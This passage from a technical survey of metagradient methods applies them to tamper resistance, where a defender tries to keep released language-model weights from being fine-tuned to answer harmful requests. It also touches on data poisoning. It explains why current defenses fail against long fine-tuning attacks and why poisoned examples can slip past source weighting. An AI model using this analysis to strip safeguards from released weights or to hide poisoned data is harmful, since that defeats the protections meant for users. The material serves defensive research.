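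All directions share one learning rate, and any rate above 2 would make the steepest one diverge. Lowering the rate reduces the noise in the steep directions, which lowers the loss immediately. It also slows progress in the flat directions, but that affects the loss only much later. A schedule chosen one step ahead therefore lowers the rate too soon. Its expected loss after 250 steps was 63.86, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed settings and 4.25 for a schedule optimized over all 250 steps. The 250-step schedule kept the rate high for about 50 steps before reducing it.

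The bias arises only with both noise and a mix of steep and flat directions. Without noise, the one-step schedule matched the optimized one. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger batches, or optimizers that even out the curvature, might therefore reduce the bias.

They then trained a small network on handwritten digits and optimized its initial learning rate and how fast the rate decayed. The best decay exponent for a 100-step horizon differed from the best for 20,000 steps by a factor of more than 100. After 20,000 steps, the network with the 100-step schedule had over a thousand times the training loss of the one with the 20,000-step schedule, though the gap in classification errors was smaller. In another test, they adjusted the learning rate during training by looking five steps ahead, and the rate quickly fell to very small values wherever it started. Looking ahead on a single repeated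 batch removed the noise but pushed the rate so high that training became unstable.

Wu and colleagues point out that short horizons do no harm when the real run is also short. A relearning test with a fixed budget of 100 steps is short enough for a verifier to differentiate through all of them. A defender training for tamper resistance can't count on a short run, because the attacker decides when to stop. On the parabola, a defender who simulates 10 steps would greatly overestimate how much of the starting weight's influence survives a 500-step attack.

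### Metaparameters for which the bias is mild

Truncation bias may be especially bad for learning rates. *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training* (Raghu, Lorraine and colleagues, 2021) argues that a learning rate affects how fast training approaches its end point but not where that point is, whereas weight decay and changes to the training data do move it. The paper cites earlier work that optimized metaparameters of this second kind over short horizons without seeing the bias.

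The paper's own test used images of handwritten digits. The digits were rotated by about 90 degrees during fine-tuning, and the outer loop had to find the best average rotation for pretraining, starting from 45 degrees. The exact method differentiated through 500 steps of pretraining and 500 of fine-tuning. The approximate method differentiated through one fine-tuning step and used a one-term form of implicit differentiation for pretraining.

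| Method | Time | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization (45 degrees) | none | 80.1% |
| Exact, stopped early | about 30 minutes | 83.4% |
| Cheap method | about 30 minutes | 87.6% |
| Exact | about 20 hours | 88.0% |
| Best rotation, known in advance | none | 88.3% |

The approximate method lost 0.4 percentage points and used 2% to 3% of the compute. This is good evidence for one metaparameter in a network with a single hidden layer. Since the method combines two approximations, the result doesn't show how much error comes from each. In a larger experiment, on heart recordings, Raghu and colleagues found that the number of fine-tuning steps they differentiated through made little difference, as long as it was at least one.

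This is consistent with the example in which a ten-step run pushed $z$ to 10.5, even though $z$ moves the end point there, because that run restarts from $w_0$ every time. Raghu and colleagues keep the pretrained weights from one outer step to the next, so pretraining stays close to convergence. Their short window therefore sits at the end of a long run, where the parabola also predicts little harm from truncation. A developer who reweights training data can keep the weights in the same way, but a defender can't, because every simulated attack has to start again from the weights to be released.

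In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, a longer window also makes the gradient noisier. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (Vuorio, Beck and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect on simple gambling problems in which an agent picks repeatedly from options with unknown payoffs. The two metaparameters were the learning rates for the early and late parts of the agent's training. Longer windows generally reduced the bias, though perhaps not at every increase in length, but added much more noise. With a correction for sampling, the full window of 79 updates gave an unbiased gradient, but its variance was several orders of magnitude higher than with a one-step window. Part of that gap arose because the one-step gradients were about a tenth the size of the true ones.

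The sampling correction is necessary because an agent's learning rate affects its behavior, and so the data it learns from next. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset has no such feedback, so simulating it would avoid this source of noise. In a second test, where an agent searched a grid for rewards, the window length largely determined which solution the outer loop found. Vuorio and colleagues conclude that every estimator they tried, including evolution strategies, had severe drawbacks. A later variant, persistent evolution strategies, aims to remove truncation bias.

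### Starting weights and the first-order approximation

Truncation gives a derivative of exactly zero for the starting weights, however much they affect the outcome. Their whole metagradient comes from $a_0$, which is computed only if the backward pass reaches the start of training. A defender who differentiates through only the last 499 steps of a 500-step attack therefore gets no information about which weights to release.

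Backpropagating through the whole fine-tuning run may not help either, because the exact gradient can vanish as fine-tuning converges. Raghu and colleagues avoid this by stopping fine-tuning after a few steps. A defender who did the same would be preparing for an attacker who fine-tunes for only a few steps.

Tamper-resistance work has therefore turned to the first-order approximation, which Tamirisa and colleagues use to train TAR. It comes from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (MAML), by Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017). They wanted to find starting weights from which a model learns a new task in a few steps, which is the opposite of a defender's goal. They found that dropping the second derivatives barely changed accuracy on a standard image-classification test.

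On the parabola, the approximation replaces $(1-sh)^T$ with 1. At $sh = 0.01$, the true value is 0.53 after 64 steps, so the approximation is too large by a factor of about two, and after 1,000 steps by a factor of about 23,000.

If all directions had the same curvature, only the gradient's size would be wrong, and a smaller outer step would compensate. But suppose two directions have $sh = 0.1$ and $sh = 0.001$. After 64 attack steps, 0.1% of a change in the first direction remains, compared with 94% of a change in the second. The first-order gradient doesn't account for this difference, so much of the outer loop's update goes into changes that the attack will undo.

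A single attack step shows what the approximation keeps. Let $g$ and $H$ be the gradient and Hessian of the attacker's loss at the starting weights, and $H_\Phi$ the Hessian of the defender's score. For a small step size $s$, the exact metagradient is approximately

$$\nabla\Phi \;-\; s\,H_\Phi\, g \;-\; s\,H\,\nabla\Phi.$$

The middle term appears because the attack has moved the weights to a point where the score has a different gradient. The last term appears because changing the starting weights changes the attacker's own gradient. The first-order approximation keeps the middle term and drops the last. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) uses this kind of expansion for MAML, where both loops use data from the same task. In that case the two corrections are equal on average, so the approximation keeps half of the total correction. They need not be equal when the attacker and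 defender have different objectives. The dropped term also describes how the released weights could steer the attack, which is what a defender most wants to control. The outer loop simulates a new attack at each step, so its score still reflects any such effect once it occurs, but the approximate gradient doesn't point toward it.

Even in MAML's own setting, the first-order method's error doesn't go away with more training. In an example with two tasks and one inner step of size 0.5, the first task's loss is a parabola with curvature 1 and a minimum at 0, and the second's has curvature 0.1 and a minimum at 1. The best shared starting weight is 0.27, but the first-order method settles at 0.16, and ordinary training that ignores the inner step settles at 0.09.

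Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2019), in *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, prove that the gap is general. With one inner step of size $s$, they cannot guarantee that the first-order method brings the true metagradient below a level proportional to $s\sigma$, where $\sigma$ measures how much the tasks' gradients differ from their average. The error is negligible if the step is small or the tasks are similar. Neither is a safe assumption for a defense, because an attack takes many steps and its goal conflicts with the defender's. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) also calls the bias "irreducible".

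The first-order approximation can also produce updates in the wrong direction. *Towards Omni-generalizable Neural Methods for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2023), which trains networks to plan delivery routes, attributes unstable training to this problem. The first-order update improves the adapted weights but may not improve the starting weights, especially early in training. The paper therefore uses second derivatives at first and switches to the first-order gradient later. A defender could try the same, but the early phase would then need the memory that the first-order gradient is meant to save.

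### Danskin's theorem and its conditions

In ordinary adversarial training, developers ignore how the attack depends on the weights, and they have a theorem to justify it. Let the defender choose $\theta$ and the attacker choose $\delta$ from a set $S$, and let the worst case be

$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in S} g(\theta,\delta).$$

By Danskin's theorem, if a single $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then $\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*)$, so the defender can find the worst attack, hold it constant and differentiate. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which used the theorem to justify adversarial training on images, lists its conditions: the set $S$ must be compact (for ordinary numbers, closed and bounded) and independent of $\theta$, and the gradient of $g$ with respect to $\theta$ must exist and vary continuously.

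A small example shows why the attacker's choice can be held constant when differentiating the worst case. Let $g = \theta\delta - \delta^2/2$, with $\theta$ and $\delta$ between $-1$ and 1. The attacker maximizes $g$ by choosing $\delta^* = \theta$, so the worst case is $\theta^2/2$ and its derivative is $\theta$. Differentiating $g$ with $\delta$ held at $\delta^*$ gives $\delta^*$, which is also $\theta$. The attacker's choice does shift when $\theta$ changes, but $g$ is flat in $\delta$ at its maximum, so a small shift has no first-order effect on $g$.

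The theorem doesn't hold if the attacker stops early. If the attacker stops halfway, at $\delta = \theta/2$, the result is $3\theta^2/8$. Its derivative is $0.75\theta$, but holding $\delta$ constant gives $0.5\theta$. The error is worse if the attacker and defender have different objectives. Suppose the attacker still plays $\delta = \theta$, but the defender wants to minimize $\delta^2 - \theta^2/2$. Substituting $\delta = \theta$ gives $\theta^2/2$, so the defender should move $\theta$ toward zero. Holding $\delta$ constant instead gives a derivative of $-\theta$, so gradient descent would move $\theta$ away from zero.

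Researchers already debate the theorem's use for images. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply when the attack is inexact, but that adversarial training generally works in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a poor attack can make the outer gradient misleading, and that people usually stop the attack early.

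Even when an attack is optimal, following the gradient at that attack can increase the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* gives a counterexample to a corollary in the 2017 paper, in which this happens at any learning rate. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that several attacks can be equally damaging, and the right direction depends on all of them because a step that weakens one can strengthen another. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) rejects the assumption that the attacker maximizes the same loss the defender minimizes.

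Fine-tuning attacks are further from the theorem's conditions. The attacker's "perturbation" is the change in the weights, $w_T - w_0$. The set of changes he can reach in a given number of steps is not fixed, because it depends on $w_0$. Ordinary fine-tuning also doesn't search for the worst change. Finally, the attacker reduces his loss on harmful text, while the defender scores something else, such as refusals, along with general usefulness.

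On the parabola, the biggest problem is the mismatch between the attacker's and defender's losses. If the defender's score is the attacker's loss with the sign reversed, its slope approaches zero as the attack converges. The first-order and exact gradients then both vanish, so the factor of 23,000 between them hardly matters. But if the defender wants the final weight to be at some other point $c$, the first-order gradient approaches the nonzero value $z - c$. The outer loop then keeps moving the released weight in the same direction, even though each simulated attack still ends at $z$.

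A defender could restore the theorem's conditions by instead simulating an attacker who maximizes harm, as the defender measures it, within a fixed distance $r$ of the released weights. On the parabola, if the target is farther away than $r$, this attacker always moves by exactly $r$, so the final weight shifts by the same amount as the starting weight and the first-order factor of 1 is correct. The resulting defense would cover only attackers who stay within that distance, and a real attacker can keep training past it.

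## Theory and experiments: implicit differentiation and its assumptions

Implicit differentiation uses only the point where training ended, whereas unrolling and its shortcuts follow all or part of the path that training took. If the inner run has converged, the gradient of its loss is zero at that point, and that condition is enough to work out how the trained weights shift when a metaparameter changes.

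### The formula

Write $L(w,z)$ for the inner loss and $w^*(z)$ for the weights that minimize it. At those weights

$$\nabla_w L\big(w^*(z), z\big) = 0.$$

This is true for every $z$, so the left side stays at zero as $z$ changes. Differentiating it with respect to $z$ gives

$$H\,\frac{dw^*}{dz} + M = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dw^*}{dz} = -H^{-1}M.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the inner loss at $w^*$, and $M$ is the change in the inner gradient when $z$ changes and the weights stay put. A change in $z$ tilts the loss surface by $M$, and the minimum moves until the curvature $H$ cancels the tilt. The metagradient is then

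$$\frac{d\Phi}{dz} = -\nabla\Phi(w^*)\,H^{-1}M,$$

plus any direct effect of $z$ on the score. On the one-weight parabola, $H = h$ and $M = -h$, so the derivative of the trained weight is 1. Unrolling gave 0.99996 after 1,000 steps.

If $z$ is the weight on a training example, the matching column of $M$ is that example's gradient at the trained weights. The formula is then the classical influence function, which researchers also use to check unlearning.

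Evaluating the formula requires only the final weights, regardless of the optimizer or the number of training steps. As Rajeswaran and colleagues note, the inner run can even include non-differentiable steps.

### Avoiding the inverse

Inverting the Hessian of a model with $m$ weights takes about $m^3$ operations, or $10^{27}$ for a billion weights. But the formula uses only the vector $q = \nabla\Phi\,H^{-1}$, which solves $qH = \nabla\Phi$. Two standard methods find $q$ using the same Hessian-vector products as unrolling.

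*Conjugate gradient* improves a guess at $q$ using one such product per iteration. The number of iterations grows with the square root of the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, and the method relies on every curvature being positive.

The *Neumann series* is the matrix version of $1/(1-r) = 1 + r + r^2 + \dots$:

$$H^{-1} = s\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}(I - sH)^j.$$

It converges if $sh$ lies between 0 and 2 for every curvature $h$. In practice the program stops after $K$ terms. On the parabola, that gives

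$$h\cdot s\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}(1-sh)^j = 1-(1-sh)^K.$$

With $sh = 0.01$ and $K = 10$ this is 0.096, or about 10% of the true value, the same as backpropagating through only the last ten steps. *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud, 2019) shows that this match is general: around converged weights, $K$ Neumann terms give the same result as $K$ unrolled steps. Truncated backpropagation has to store the last $K$ states, while the Neumann series reuses the final weights, so its memory use doesn't grow with $K$. It doesn't save compute, because reaching 99% of the true value on the parabola still takes 459 terms.

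Conjugate gradient would solve the parabola in one iteration, but it works less well on neural networks. When Lorraine and colleagues trained an image classifier together with a small network that altered the classifier's training images, conjugate gradient was unstable and did no better than replacing $H^{-1}$ with the identity matrix.

### What Lorraine and colleagues tuned

That small network had 6,659 weights, all of them metaparameters. The classifier reached 92.6% test accuracy with the network untuned, 94.6% when it was tuned using three Neumann terms, and 94.7% using three unrolled steps. Replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature, gave 94.1%, so three quarters of the gain from the Neumann terms was possible without estimating the inverse.

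The largest useful test in "Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation" used an LSTM, an older type of language model, with 13 million weights. It tuned 1.7 million settings, mostly dropout rates, which are the chances of switching off parts of the network during training. Test perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word, fell from 71.9 to 66.1. Tuning only seven settings gave 66.4, so the rest contributed very little. Both runs took about 5 hours, compared with 28 hours for a search without gradients that reached 69.3.

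The method also tuned over 50 million metaparameters, one regularization strength for each weight of an image classifier. But the experiment used just 50 training and 50 validation images, to test whether the outer loop could overfit the validation set. Validation accuracy reached 100%, but accuracy on new images was much lower. A developer who tunes millions of data weights against a small set of safety tests risks overfitting those tests in the same way.

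These experiments show that the number of metaparameters is no obstacle. They provide less evidence about whether the size of the inner model is one, since DeepSeek-V4 has about 120,000 times as many weights as the LSTM.

### Runs that stop before convergence

Pretraining usually ends when the budget runs out, and an attacker can also stop training before the gradient reaches zero. On the parabola, the implicit formula gives a derivative of 1 regardless of how long training lasted, but the true derivative is 0.096 after 10 steps and 0.634 after 100.

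A truncated Neumann series can correct for this. With $K$ equal to the number of training steps $T$, it gives exactly $1-(1-sh)^T$, the right answer for a run that stopped early. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) explains that the match holds for quadratic losses because their curvature is constant. In a real network the curvature changes during training, but the series uses only its final value.

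The implicit derivative can also have the wrong sign. If the loss curves downward, with $sh = -0.01$, the weight moves away from $z$, and after 1,000 steps its derivative with respect to $z$ is about $-21{,}000$. The implicit formula still gives $+1$, because it relies on the assumption that training has settled at $z$, even though $z$ is now a maximum of the loss.

### When many solutions fit equally well

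A network with more weights than its training data can pin down has directions in which the loss is flat. The Hessian is then singular, which means that it has no inverse. Two weights are enough to see the problem. Let the inner loss be $(w_1 + w_2 - z)^2/2$, which is zero anywhere on the line $w_1 + w_2 = z$. Gradient descent from the starting weights $(a, b)$ goes to the nearest point on that line, where

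$$w_1 = \frac{z + a - b}{2}.$$

If the outer score depends on $w_1$, the score also depends on where training started. The formula needs a replacement for $H^{-1}$, and Vicol and colleagues use the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest response consistent with the data. Here, the resulting derivative of $w_1$ with respect to $z$ is $\tfrac12$, which is correct for gradient descent.

In practice, truncating the Neumann series avoids the singularity. Vicol and colleagues show that using $K$ terms is approximately equivalent to adding a constant $\epsilon = 1/(sK)$ to every curvature before inverting. On the parabola with $sh = 0.01$ and $K = 10$, this approximation gives 0.091, close to the truncated series' 0.096. As with truncated backpropagation, nearly flat directions lose most of their effect.

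How this affects the outer loop depends on how many good solutions there are. Vicol and colleagues had the outer loop choose the heights of 13 training points so that a curve fitted to them would pass through one target point. Many choices work, and every approximation found one, but using fewer Neumann terms led to solutions with larger values. This is harmless for a developer who needs only some data mixture that works, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret the particular weights.

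Bilevel optimization also requires choosing where each inner run begins. A *cold start* trains from the original starting weights every time. A *warm start* continues from the weights left by the previous outer step, which takes far less compute and, according to Vicol and colleagues, is common in large-scale work. They compared the two on ten-class problems, where random guessing is right 10% of the time. In one task the outer loop made ten artificial images to replace a whole training set, and in the other it learned how to alter 50 real training images.

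| Method | Ten artificial digits | Ten artificial color images | Altered digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 89.1% | 46.9% | 84.9% |
| Warm start | 97.5% | 59.8% | 92.8% |
| Warm start, then retrained from scratch | 17.1% | 8.9% | 9.2% |

Warm start looked better at first, but a model retrained with the final metaparameters had roughly chance accuracy. The artificial images had kept changing during the search, and the warm-started model had learned from all their earlier versions, so its weights held information that the final images did not.

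This qualifies the apparent advantage, when reweighting data, of carrying model weights over from one outer step to the next. The carried-over model may be good even if the data weights are useless for training another. The result may not be typical, because Vicol and colleagues used linear classifiers and small networks, and ten images leave much undetermined. They also cite earlier work on regularization strengths in which retraining improved the model. Still, a simple check is to retrain from scratch with the final metaparameters.

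In *Select-then-differentiate*, Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026) study when a metagradient exists if the inner solutions form a connected surface. They assume that the developer gets whichever solution has the best outer score. If exactly one solution is best, the metagradient exists and the pseudoinverse formula gives it. If two are tied, a tiny change in $z$ can switch the choice between them, creating a kink in the best attainable score. They construct an example with infinitely many kinks in an arbitrarily small range of $z$, even though both losses are smooth.

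Their method samples several inner solutions, keeps the best and differentiates at that point. The computation needed for its guarantee grows exponentially with the dimension of the solution surface, and the full calculation takes too much compute for large language models. A variant that needs less compute gave the best math scores of the methods compared, in tests that fine-tuned a small set of weights added to models of 7 to 32 billion weights. This result is encouraging for the idea of choosing among solutions, but it doesn't test the formula.

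The optimistic assumption suits a developer who controls training and can keep the best of several runs, but an attacker would keep the run that is worst for the defender. Vicol and colleagues note that the pessimistic version, which assumes this worst case, is harder to compute, and that common algorithms find neither the best solution nor the worst.

### Why the starting weights drop out

Data weights appear in the inner loss, so their $M$ is nonzero. The model's starting weights don't appear in that loss, so changing them doesn't change the inner gradient at any given point. Their $M$ is therefore zero, and so is the implicit metagradient.

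That answer is right when the loss has a unique minimum, because training then ends in the same place wherever it starts, but it can be wrong when there are many minima. In the two-weight example, the true derivative of $w_1$ with respect to its starting value $a$ is $\tfrac12$, but the formula gives zero. Tamper resistance depends on this influence of the starting weights, which survives in directions where the attacker's loss is flat. The learning rate doesn't appear in the loss either, so implicit differentiation can't help a verifier choose one for a relearning test.

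Implicit MAML, the method of Rajeswaran and colleagues, brings the starting weights back with a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w_0\rVert^2$ on the inner loss. The convergence condition becomes $\nabla L(w^*) + \lambda(w^* - w_0) = 0$, and differentiating it with respect to $w_0$ gives

$$\frac{dw^*}{dw_0} = \left(I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}H\right)^{-1}.$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than any downward curvature, this inverse exists even where $H$ is singular. Rajeswaran and colleagues found it with five conjugate-gradient iterations. Their experiments all used small networks. In distinguishing 20 handwritten characters from one example each, implicit MAML reached 94.5% accuracy with ordinary gradient descent in the inner run and 96.2% with a more powerful optimizer. Full backpropagation reached 95.8% and the first-order approximation 89.4%. Backpropagation filled a 12-gigabyte GPU at about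 16 inner steps, while the implicit method's memory use stayed constant as the number of steps grew. On a harder set of natural images, the differences in accuracy were within the margin of error.

A defender might use the penalty to imitate an attack of limited length. Setting $\lambda = 1/(sT)$ makes the surviving influence on the parabola $1/(1 + shT)$, where the true value is $(1-sh)^T$. For a 500-step attack in a flat direction, with $sh = 0.0001$, both are 0.95. In a steeper direction, with $sh = 0.01$, the penalty gives 0.17 and the true value is 0.007, so the penalty is too optimistic by a factor of about 25.

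Researchers can also measure how the inner run responds to a metaparameter. In *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026) change one metaparameter, repeat the run and divide the change in the trained weights by the change in the metaparameter. They then multiply the result by the gradient of the outer score, which they can compute normally. This method doesn't need access to the inner loss, so it would work with an attacker's training code that nobody can differentiate. It would also capture the effect of the starting weights.

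One sweep over $n$ metaparameters takes $n + 1$ inner runs. If the metaparameters are a billion released weights and each inner run is a fine-tuning attack, one sweep takes about a billion attacks. The main convergence proof also assumes that the inner problem has a unique solution and that the output varies smoothly with the metaparameters. In some of Kwok and colleagues' image experiments, the final distance between two runs hardly depended on the size of the initial change, so dividing that distance by a tiny change would give a huge, meaningless derivative. Qiu and colleagues tested their method on data weighting for a language model with a billion weights, and it reached a training loss similar to that of methods with full access to the inner loss.

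### Penalty methods and ScaleBiO

It is possible to avoid second derivatives altogether by turning the inner problem into a constraint. Instead of requiring that $w$ be the result of training, require that its training loss be as low as any weights $u$ can achieve:

$$\min_{z,\,w}\ \Phi(w) \quad\text{subject to}\quad L(w,z) - \min_u L(u,z) = 0.$$

Then replace the constraint with a penalty of strength $\rho$:

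$$\min_{z,\,w}\ \max_u\ \ \Phi(w) + \rho\,\big[L(w,z) - L(u,z)\big].$$

The program trains two copies of the model. Copy $u$ minimizes the training loss alone, and copy $w$ minimizes the training loss and the outer score together. The gradient for the metaparameters is

$$\rho\left[\frac{\partial L(w,z)}{\partial z} - \frac{\partial L(u,z)}{\partial z}\right],$$

with no Hessian in it. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ScaleBiO*, apply this to the mixture of sources in a fine-tuning set, with the loss on a validation set as the outer score. For a source's weight, the bracket is just the difference between the two copies' losses on that source. If the copy that also sees the validation data does better on a source, that source is useful for validation and its share tends to rise.

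The parabola shows what the approximation costs. With the outer score $(w-1)^2/2$, copy $u$ settles at $z$ and copy $w$ settles between $z$ and 1. The penalty gradient comes to

$$\frac{\rho h}{1+\rho h}\,(z-1),$$

where the true metagradient is $z - 1$. At $\rho = 100$, which Pan and colleagues used for their larger instruction-following and math experiments, a direction with $h = 1$ keeps 99% of its gradient and one with $h = 0.01$ keeps half. This is the same loss of flat directions that a truncated Neumann series causes. Pan and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\rho$, but only if the inner loss curves upward everywhere. Even then, their bound requires 128 times as many steps to halve the metagradient.

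ScaleBiO updates both copies and the source weights together, without waiting for either copy to converge. To save memory, it changes only a randomly chosen block of each copy's weights at a time. This let Pan and colleagues run it on a 32-billion-weight model with eight H100 GPUs, while a bilevel method that uses second derivatives ran out of memory on models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They estimate that their experiments took about 6,000 GPU-hours in total.

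In the math experiments, each method chose 20,000 training examples from ten sources. The scores are accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school math problems:

| Model | Equal weights | Better of two other selection methods | ScaleBiO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.6% | 53.8% | 56.2% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 65.0% | 71.6% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.3% | 57.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 78.1% | out of memory | 87.1% |

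These scores come from models newly fine-tuned on data sampled with the final weights, so ScaleBiO passes the retraining check that Vicol and colleagues' warm-started models failed.

It is less clear that the learned weights explain the gains. For Qwen-2-7B, the three largest weights were 0.132, 0.125 and 0.102, and equal weighting would give each source 0.1. The learned and equal mixtures can differ in at most about 7% of their examples, a small change to account for nine points of accuracy. The particular examples drawn or the training settings may explain part of the gain.

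The instruction-following experiment raises a similar doubt. Pan and colleagues included nine translated datasets as irrelevant sources. For Gemma-2-9B, the Portuguese, Korean and Italian datasets received the three largest weights, together 46% of the total, and the model still scored slightly above the alternatives. A developer looking for hostile data therefore could not assume that a source with a high weight is sound. In an easier test on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, ScaleBiO did give almost no weight to a source whose answers had all been replaced by a single period. But a poisoner would hide bad examples among good ones, and a single weight for the whole source cannot separate them.

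Nor does the penalty method help with tamper resistance. The starting weights are absent from $L$, so both terms in the bracket are zero.

Pan and colleagues tuned at most 18 source weights and did not try pretraining, which they say would take a huge amount of compute. Learning source weights on a small model and reusing them on a larger one might take less compute. Source weights learned on Llama-3-8B raised Llama-3-70B's score on a conversation benchmark from 7.85 to 8.05 out of 10. However, the learned weights differed greatly between model families, so the small model would probably have to be closely related to the large one.

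## Theory and experiments: evolution strategies

Penalty methods avoid second derivatives but still need gradients of both losses, whereas evolution strategies need only a score at the end of the inner run. The outer loop makes random changes to the metaparameters, runs the inner training with each change, and moves the metaparameters toward the changes that scored well.

### The estimator and the smoothed objective

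Write $F(z) = \Phi(x_T(z))$ for the score after a full inner run. The usual estimator works with antithetic pairs, meaning that it tries each random change together with its opposite. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, note that pairing drastically reduces the noise. For $d$ metaparameters, draw $N$ lists $\epsilon_i$ of $d$ standard normal random numbers and choose a perturbation size $\sigma$. The estimate is

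$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{F(z+\sigma\epsilon_i) - F(z-\sigma\epsilon_i)}{2\sigma}\;\epsilon_i.$$

The fraction is the slope along $\epsilon_i$. Suppose the true gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the first draw is $(0.5, 2)$. The slope along it is 0.5, so the estimate is $(0.25, 1)$, which points mostly in the wrong direction. Over many pairs, the estimates average to the true gradient, $(1, 0)$.

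On average, this gives the gradient of a smoothed objective, $\mathbb{E}[F(z+\sigma\epsilon)]$, rather than of $F$, which helps on jagged landscapes. Take $F(z) = z^2/2 + 0.01\sin(1000z)$, a parabola with tiny ripples. Its exact slope near $z = 1$ swings between $-9$ and $11$, so the exact gradient is useless. With $\sigma = 0.01$, smoothing multiplies the ripples by $e^{-50}$ and leaves a slope of $z$. The estimate also can't explode, because if the score lies between 0 and 1, no measured slope can exceed $1/(2\sigma)$. But smoothing also erases real features narrower than $\sigma$.

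Memory use doesn't depend on the horizon, because each inner run only goes forward and keeps only its current optimizer state. But each outer step takes $2N$ complete inner runs, though they can all run in parallel.

With evolution strategies, neither the score nor the inner training run has to be differentiable, so the score can be the share of harmful requests that the attacked model answers, and the inner run can include reinforcement learning.

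### How the noise grows with the number of metaparameters

If the score is linear near $z$, the expected squared error of the estimate is

$$\frac{d+1}{N}\,\lVert\nabla F\rVert^2,$$

a formula that Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, use as their baseline. The table gives the typical error as a multiple of the gradient's length, and the number of inner runs needed to bring it down to half that length.

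| Metaparameters | Error with 30 pairs | Inner runs for an error of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 48 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 168 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 80,008 |
| 1 billion | 5,774 | 8 billion |

Evolution strategies can tune five training settings with a manageable amount of compute. If the landscape is smooth enough for the exact gradient to be useful, they are a poor choice for tuning weights on 10,000 training examples, because REPLAY computes the whole metagradient with a few training runs' worth of compute.

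### Persistent evolution strategies

Waiting for an entire inner run before each outer update is slow. The obvious shortcut is to score short segments of the run, but this brings back short-horizon bias. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein remove that bias with persistent evolution strategies (PES), which work as follows:

1. Start both members of each pair from the same initial state, and set the pair's running sum $\xi$ to zero.
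2. Draw a fresh $\epsilon$. Train one member for $K$ steps with metaparameters $z+\sigma\epsilon$ and the other with $z-\sigma\epsilon$, each continuing from its own state.
3. Add $\epsilon$ to $\xi$.
4. Divide the difference between the two members' losses over this segment by $2\sigma$ and multiply it by $\xi$. Average over all pairs and update $z$.
5. Return to step 2 without resetting the states or the sums, until the inner run ends.

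Ordinary truncated evolution strategies start every copy from a common state at each segment and multiply the loss by the latest $\epsilon$ alone, so they miss the effect of $z$ on earlier segments. On the one-weight parabola with $sh = 0.01$ and segments of 10 steps, the weight after three segments has a derivative of 0.260 with respect to $z$. The third segment contributes 0.096, the second 0.086 and the first 0.078, and truncation finds only the third segment's contribution. In PES, the loss in the third segment depends on all three perturbations, and multiplying it by their sum recovers all three contributions.

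The outer score has to be a sum of losses along the run. If only the final score matters, the program can add up the changes in that score from one segment to the next. In practice, a small bias remains because $z$ changes during the inner run, so the current state partly reflects older values of $z$. Small outer steps keep this bias low.

Accumulating perturbations adds noise because the variance of $\xi$ grows with the number of segments. How much this matters depends on how the gradients in different segments are related. Vicol and colleagues derived cases in which the estimator's variance grows in proportion to the number of segments and others in which it shrinks. When they tested a tiny language model on 10,000 characters of text, the variance first fell and then rose linearly as they cut the text into more segments. Adding the exact gradient of the latest segment, which requires differentiable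 inner steps, reduced the variance by one to two orders of magnitude.

The main experiments on persistent evolution strategies (PES) are small, but they directly test whether it avoids the bias caused by short truncations. In a one-parameter problem where short truncations give a gradient with the wrong sign, backpropagation through 1 or 10 steps failed, while PES with 1,000 perturbed copies nearly matched the exact gradient. The second experiment tuned a learning-rate schedule for a 5,000-step run on handwritten digits, using segments of 10 or 100 steps. Truncated evolution strategies settled on a poor schedule, while PES found the right region. PES also succeeded when the objective was validation accuracy, which has no useful gradient. In a third test, PES tuned 29 settings of an image classifier at once, including the number of units in each layer, and reached a lower loss than random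 search with less compute.

PES suits metaparameters that act throughout training, such as learning rates and data weights. It doesn't help a defender adjust the released weights, because changing them halfway through a simulated attack can't affect that attack. The defender still has to score full runs.

### Learned optimizers

The largest bilevel uses of evolution strategies train learned optimizers, small neural networks that replace hand-designed update rules such as Adam. The metaparameters are the small network's weights, and each inner run uses that network to train another model. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) write in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that researchers in this field turned to evolution strategies because backpropagated metagradients explode or vanish over long runs.

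In *VeLO*, Metz and Harrison (2022) describe an optimizer trained with about 4,000 TPU-months of compute. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) reports that its inner tasks included Transformers (the architecture behind most language models) of various sizes. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) put VeLO's training compute at about ten times that of GPT-3 and found that VeLO failed on models with more than 600 million weights.

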